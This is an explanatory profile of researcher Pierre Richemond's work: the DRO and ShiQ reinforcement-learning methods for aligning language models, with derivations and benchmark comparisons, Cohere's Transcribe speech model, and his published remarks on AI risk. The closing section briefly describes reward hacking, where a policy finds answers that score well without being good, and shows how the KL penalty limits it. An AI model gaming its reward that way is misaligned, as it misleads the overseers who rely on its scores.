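Theorem 1 of the paper states that the optimal policy and the soft value function, $(\pi^*,V^*)$, minimise this loss. They are the only minimum if, for every prompt, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can produce exactly the same set of answers. The loss is never negative, and it is zero at $(\pi^*,V^*)$. If another pair $(\pi,V)$ also has zero loss, then $\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V(x))/\tau}$ for every possible answer. Because probabilities must add up to 1, $V$ must equal $V^*$. Training can therefore adjust the policy and the value function without enforcing the relation between them.

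The condition on the answers is essential. The earlier example has two answers with rewards 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.5 and $\tau=1$. If the data contained only the better answer, any probability $p$ for that answer would give zero loss, provided that $V=1-\log 2p$.

Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible answers to each prompt. If a dataset has just one answer per prompt, a flexible enough value network could set $V(x)$ equal to each recorded reward, which would bring the loss to zero while the policy stays at the reference. DRO can learn from such data only because a value network trained on many prompts doesn't fit every reward exactly.

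The practical algorithm is DRO-V. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, answers and rewards from the dataset.
2. For each, compute the error $\delta=r-V(x)-\tau\rho(x,y)$.
3. Change the value network's weights in the direction $\delta\,\nabla V(x)$.
4. Change the policy's weights in the direction $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$.

If an answer scored higher than the two networks together imply, both the value of the prompt and the probability of the answer go up. Strictly, the gradient of the loss has an extra factor of $\tau$ in the fourth step. Richemond and colleagues divide it out because this worked better in practice, probably because the loss is otherwise much more sensitive to one network than to the other. (The algorithm as printed is also missing a $\tau$ in the term that pulls the policy back to the reference, which makes no difference at the default $\tau=1$.)

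### Why the value function is more than a baseline

Policy gradient methods have long subtracted a value from the reward to reduce random variation in the updates. When the policy learns from its own answers, an error in that value doesn't change the average update, because $\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0$. But DRO's answers come from $\pi_{\text{data}}$. The sum becomes $\sum_y\pi_{\text{data}}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which generally isn't zero, so an error in the value makes the learned policy wrong too.

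In the two-answer example, if both answers are equally common in the data, the correct value of $V$ is 0.620, and the formula in the proof above gives the optimal probabilities, 0.731 and 0.269. If $V$ is fixed at 0.81 instead, the same formula gives 0.605 and 0.222, which add up to only 0.827. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing 0.173 has to be divided between the two answers. The loss is lowest when most of it goes to the better answer, because adding a given amount to a larger probability changes its logarithm less. The fitted probability of the better answer is then about 0.761, compared with the optimal 0.731. Leaving $V$ out, which means fixing it at 0, gives about 0.657.

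Richemond and colleagues prove a bound on this error. Let $\pi_V$ be the policy fitted with a fixed $V$, and let $\varepsilon(x)$ be the difference between $V(x)$ and the best value function for that policy. Then

$$\big|\log\pi_V(y|x)-\log\pi^*(y|x)\big|\le\frac{2\,|\varepsilon(x)|}{\tau}\,\max_{y'}\left|1-\frac{\pi_V(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y'|x)}\right|$$

With $V$ fixed at 0.81, the right-hand side is about 0.16, and the larger of the two actual errors is 0.12. Offline data make the problem worse because, through the last factor, a given error in $V$ can matter more as the policy moves further from the one that generated the answers.

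### Tests against KTO

The main competing method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues had published a few months earlier. It also learns from single answers marked good or bad. KTO measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference does, subtracts an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve inspired by research on how people weigh gains and losses. KTO has no value network, and Richemond and colleagues object that it in effect assumes the same $V$ for every prompt in a batch.

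They compared the methods on two of Google's T5 models, T5-L with 770 million parameters and T5-XL with 3 billion. Both had already been trained to follow instructions, and these starting versions served as the reference policies. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several answers to each prompt. PaLM 2 then judged which of two answers was more helpful for each of 5,000 test prompts.

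| Win rate, first over second | T5-L | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V over the reference | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO over the reference | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V over KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The standard deviations for the direct comparisons with KTO were 1.0 points or less, so random variation in the choice of test prompts doesn't explain DRO-V's lead. But the lead was smaller with the larger model, and the setup may have favoured DRO-V. KTO needs yes-or-no labels, so the team marked an answer as good if its score was above the batch average. This discarded detail that DRO-V could use, an advantage DRO-V wouldn't have with real thumbs-up data. The best of the three $\tau$ values they tried for KTO was also the largest, 5.0, so a larger one might have done better. DRO-V used its default of 1.0, which was the best of the same three values.

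Further runs on T5-L tested DRO-V's design. Changing $\tau$ to 0.1 lowered its win rate over the reference to 70.5%, and changing it to 5.0 lowered it to 76.6%. Varying the value network's learning rate fiftyfold kept the win rate between 76.8% and 79.1%. Using a separate value network had a much larger effect. In shorter runs, DRO-V won 76.6% of comparisons with two networks, but 55.5% when a single network supplied both policy and value. With two networks but one value for the whole batch, it won 72.1%, so values specific to each prompt helped.

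The team also tried training without a value network. For a fixed policy, the best $V(x)$ is the average of $r-\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the recorded answers to $x$. Substituting this average for $V(x)$ turns the loss into half the variance of that quantity, and a variance can't be estimated from one answer. Their policy-only version, DRO-P, uses the variance across a batch of different prompts instead. It beat the reference policy but did worse than DRO-V.

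Richemond and colleagues state that their study is limited in the number of tasks and the size of the models. It also didn't include ratings from real users or a dataset with strictly one answer per prompt, the conditions that motivated the method.

### Where DRO stands

Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) ran the most direct later test of DRO in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*. They trained six models, from 77 million to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. On all six, DRO's answers were more similar to the top-rated answers than KTO's were, by two automatic measures. But on models of the type now standard for chatbots, DRO's KL divergence kept growing during training, especially on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute such instability to learning the policy and the value together. They used $\tau=1$ for every method, so a larger $\tau$ might have limited the growth.

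Their own method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), replaces DRO's value network with an estimate from all the recorded answers to a prompt. GPT-4o preferred RPO's answers to DRO's in 84% to 90% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts, but in only 50% to 59% on four other benchmarks.

RPO isn't a full replacement, however. As printed, its estimate is $\hat V(x)=\tau\log\sum_j\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)\,e^{r_j/\tau}$, summed over only the recorded answers. The target probabilities of those answers therefore add up to 1, leaving no probability for any other answer. If a prompt has only one recorded answer, its target probability is 1 whatever its score, so a thumbs-down would have the same effect as a thumbs-up. Consistent with this, RPO's results worsened on every model when Faye and colleagues kept only a quarter of the answers per prompt.

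Another approach keeps the squared error but estimates $V^*$ before training the policy. A\*-PO estimates it by sampling answers from the reference model. It then trains the policy on fresh answers, where errors in the estimate are harmless on average. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes an offline version of A\*-PO among its baselines. Offline, a poor estimate would bias the policy, as in the two-answer example.

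DRO also gives one score to a whole answer. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Richemond co-wrote, calls DRO effective but notes that it can't use rewards for individual tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time.

The field has moved away from two of DRO's main choices, offline data and a value network. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a June 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, describes reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely based on fresh answers, mostly without a value network. Sampling several answers to a prompt and comparing their scores takes relatively few resources, whereas a full-sized value network takes a lot of memory. Yang and colleagues also cite a comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues in which online training consistently and substantially beat offline DPO. They present DRO as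 a way to use feedback that is easier to collect than pairs. That remains the best argument for DRO, but neither the original experiments nor those of Faye and colleagues tested it on ratings from real users.

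## What has he done since leaving Google DeepMind, and what has he said about AI risk?

Richemond moved to Cohere between May 2024, when the DRO paper still listed him at Google DeepMind, and April 2025, when *Command A* (2025) listed him among its many authors. *Command A* is Cohere's technical report on a language model with 111 billion parameters, built for business tasks such as answering questions from company documents. His contribution to the model is unclear. The AI Accelerator Institute biography from May 2026 calls him Head of Multimodal AI, meaning AI that handles sound or images as well as text. No later change of post has come to light, nor any account of why he moved.

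At Cohere he joined people working on the same problem as DRO. Cohere trained Command A partly by KL-regularised reinforcement learning, using Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), a method that Yannis Flet-Berliac and colleagues published in 2024. Richemond is not one of its authors, but Florian Strub of the BYOL team and Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar of the DRO team are. Like DRO, CoPG relies on $r(x,y)-\tau\rho(x,y)$ being equal to $V^*(x)$ under the best policy. But instead of learning $V^*$, it takes two scored answers to the same prompt and pushes their values of this quantity together:

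$$\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-\tau\rho(x,y_1)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)-\tau\rho(x,y_2)\big)\Big]^2$$

With more than two answers, CoPG sums this over all pairs. The result is a multiple of the sample variance, which the DRO team couldn't estimate from one answer per prompt. CoPG therefore doesn't need a value network, but it can't learn from thumbs-up data.

### Q-learning, one token at a time

ShiQ, short for Shifted-Q, needs neither a value network nor a second answer. Clavier and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Richemond is the eighth of ten authors. A preprint from earlier that year has an eleventh author, Eugene Tarassov, who had also worked on DRO.

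The method returns to Q-learning, one side of the equivalence that Richemond and Maginnis studied in 2017. After the text so far, $s$, a language model gives every possible next token $a$ a raw score $\ell(s,a)$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\log\pi(a|s)=\ell(s,a)-v_\ell(s),\qquad v_\ell(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}$$

Q-learning would instead give each token a value $q(s,a)$, made up of its immediate reward and the soft value of the longer text $s'$ that it leads to:

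$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\tau\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'|s')\,e^{q(s',a')/\tau}$$

At the last token, only the reward remains. This recursion is a Bellman equation, hence the paper's subtitle, *Bringing Back Bellman to LLMs*. Clavier and colleagues found three difficulties with the obvious approach, which is to treat the model's logits as $q$ and train until the two sides of the equation agree on recorded answers.

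The first problem is that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{q/\tau}$, so using the trained model would require running the reference model alongside it. They solved this by making the logits represent $q/\tau+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that an ordinary softmax over them gives the best policy.

Another difficulty comes from the starting point. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a pretrained model's logits can sit at any overall level. The Bellman equation, however, requires a particular level. If every reward were zero, the reference policy would already be the best one and training should change nothing, yet the loss would be positive and would start moving the weights. Measuring the logits relative to those of the reference model removes the problem:

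$$\tau\big(\ell(s,a)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)=r(s,a)+\tau\big(v_\ell(s')-v_{\text{ref}}(s')\big)$$

Both sides are zero when there is no reward and $\ell=\ell_{\text{ref}}$. Clavier and colleagues derive this from reward shaping, a 1999 technique that changes the rewards without changing which policy is best.

Finally, most rewards for language models arrive only when the answer is complete. The equation above links neighbouring tokens, so the effect of the reward travels back roughly one token per update, and the start of a 500-token answer would have to wait for about 500 updates. But the equation can be rearranged to

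$$\tau\big(v_\ell(s)-v_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)-\tau\big(v_\ell(s')-v_{\text{ref}}(s')\big)=r(s,a)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

When these equations are added up from position $t$ to the end of the answer, all the terms on the left cancel except the first. The ShiQ loss is the squared error in the resulting sum, taken at every position:

$$L(\ell)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\left(\sum_{k\ge t}\Big(r_k-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|s_k)}\Big)-\tau\big(v_\ell(s_t)-v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

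At the first position, the expression in the large brackets is exactly DRO's error, with $\tau(v_\ell(x)-v_{\text{ref}}(x))$ in place of $V(x)$. ShiQ therefore computes the value from the level of the policy's own logits, and it applies the same condition after every token. If each answer in the earlier example, with rewards 1 and 0, is a single token and both reference logits are 0, the trained logits are 1 and 0, which give the optimal probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The level $v$ rises from 0.693 to 1.313, and the difference of 0.620 is the soft value found before.

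ShiQ also shares DRO's weakness. Its guarantee of a unique solution holds only if the recorded answers cover everything the reference model could write. If each prompt has only one recorded answer, raising all the logits at each position by $R/\tau$, where $R$ is the answer's reward, brings the loss to zero without changing the policy. An overly flexible value network can do the same in DRO.

### How ShiQ did in tests

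Clavier and colleagues first tested small problems with known solutions. In one, an agent chooses among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and learns from data in which the worst option is by far the most common. ShiQ and CoPG both reached the optimal policy. DPO did not, because it assumes that judges sometimes pick the worse option, and the simulated judge always picked the better one.

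Their second problem tested rewards given partway through a task. An agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to a far corner. Every method learned to reach the corner when it held the only reward, worth 7. When the reward was split into 3 at the corner and 4 on another square, only ShiQ consistently collected both. DPO and CoPG learn from one score or comparison for a whole path, so they had no information about which squares gave the rewards.

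The tests on language models used Command R7B, a Cohere model with about 7 billion parameters. On public datasets of helpful and harmless answers, ShiQ raised the reward about as much as CoPG did, at a similar KL divergence, while DPO and DRO gained less. ShiQ did this without knowing which answers belonged to the same prompt. Two DRO authors were on the team, so DRO's weaker result is probably not due to careless implementation. The evidence is still thin. Each check used 128 prompts, and a reward model scored the answers, so the test shows how well each method maximised that model's scores, not whether people preferred the answers.

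ShiQ had a clearer lead on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model must call software functions in the right order over several turns of conversation. A program, rather than a reward model, checks whether the calls had the right result. ShiQ earned more reward than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO. Unlike them, it could use the position of each reward, as it was designed to do. All the training was offline, and Clavier and colleagues leave training on fresh answers to future work.

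As of April 2026, ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, listed eight papers by Richemond, the newest of which was ShiQ.

### Cohere Transcribe

According to his AI Accelerator Institute biography, Richemond leads Cohere's work on multimodal and speech systems, including the speech recogniser Cohere Transcribe. Cohere released it on 26 March as its first audio model, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it (Cohere, 2026). It has 2 billion parameters and covers 14 languages: nine European ones, Arabic, Vietnamese, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean.

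The model's encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder uses them to generate the transcript one token at a time. The decoder runs once for every token, so its size largely determines how long generating the transcript takes. Cohere put more than 90% of the parameters in the encoder and kept the decoder small. Some competitors instead add audio input to an existing language model, which is cheaper to train but slower to run. Cohere measured its model's throughput at three times that of models of similar size.

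Little of this resembles Richemond's earlier research. Cohere chose what it calls a "conventional, well-tested architecture" and trained it from scratch to predict the correct transcript. It doesn't mention BYOL-style learning or reinforcement learning. Most of the effort went into the data, half a million hours of transcribed recordings. After studying the model's errors, the team added synthetic recordings to the data. It also mixed background noise into the training audio.

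The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the transcript reads "the cat sat on a mat", one word in six is wrong and the rate is 16.7%. Cohere Transcribe averaged 5.42% over eight English test sets, about one error in 18 words. This put it first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that includes commercial systems. The table gives the average and the results of three of the eight tests, in per cent.

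| Model, March 2026 | Average | Meetings (AMI) | Earnings calls (Earnings-22) | Audiobooks (LibriSpeech clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 8.15 | 10.84 | 1.25 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47 | 10.03 | 9.53 | 1.63 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | 5.52 | 8.44 | 8.48 | 1.42 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44 | 15.95 | 11.29 | 2.01 |

Cohere Transcribe makes one fewer error per 2,000 words than Zoom's model. That lead came from meetings and audiobooks, where Cohere's model had the lowest error rates of the nine compared. It came sixth on Earnings-22, an awkward result for a model aimed at businesses, and fourth on a multilingual version of the leaderboard. Cohere also had trained annotators compare transcripts of real-world audio, and reports that they preferred its model to its competitors.

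Cohere says the user has to tell the model which language to expect, and that the model wasn't specifically trained on speech that switches languages partway through. It also says the model tends to transcribe sounds that aren't speech, so faint background noise can produce invented words. Cohere recommends filtering out such noise first.

It is less clear who runs the multimodal work than the biography suggests. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, interviewed Cassie Cao, a senior staff product manager at Cohere, about the model and wrote that she "helms the multimodal division". The biography and BetaKit may be describing the research and product sides of the same group, but neither source explains how the roles relate.

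In July 2026, Cohere followed the model with an Arabic and English version that handles regional dialects and switching between the two languages. On 7 December, it released Transcribe 2 and a 450-million-parameter model called Nano for small devices. Transcribe 2 marks the time of each word and detects the language automatically, which removes one of the original limitations. Cohere describes it as the most accurate model on the leaderboard among those whose weights anyone can download. That is a narrower claim than in March, when the first version also led the commercial systems. It is not known whether Richemond worked on Transcribe 2.

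### Statements on AI risk

A search found no talk, interview or news report from Richemond's time at Cohere in which he gives his own view of AI risk, alignment or regulation. The search didn't cover social media or combine his name with those subjects, so he may have discussed them elsewhere.

The most likely occasion was a fireside chat in London on 21 May 2026. The AI Accelerator Institute page with his biography lists it as "The Current and Future State of AI", at 09:45. But a post-event version of the institute's *Agenda* lists a different chat at that time, about who will own the technology behind world models, with Rahul Singhal of the data company Innodata as the speaker. It doesn't mention Richemond. The programme may have changed, and it is uncertain whether he spoke at all. Innodata's *The Future of Trustworthy AI*, the organiser's page for the summit, has no recording or account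 of the session.

That leaves statements he made with co-authors. The DRO paper describes alignment with human preferences as critical to the quality, helpfulness and safety of language models. "Alignment" here means training a model to give answers that people rate highly. In debates about AI risk, the word often covers more, including whether a system would pursue the goals its developers intended when nobody can check its work. The paper touches on this only where it argues for rating answers one at a time, on the grounds that comparing answers gets harder as models improve. But a person who can't tell which of two answers is better may also misjudge a single answer.

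The ShiQ paper comes closer to discussing a specific risk. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reliable reward model, which they say developers rarely have. Without one, a policy can learn reward hacking, which means finding answers that score well without being good. They say the KL penalty helps to limit this, and the formula for the optimal policy shows by how much. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times, and a flawed reward model scores it 10 points above every other answer. With $\tau=1$, the optimal policy gives the bad answer 96% of the time. With $\tau=5$, it does so 0.7% of the time, but the same penalty also limits improvements that the reward model scored correctly. ShiQ has no other safeguard against flaws in a learned reward model.
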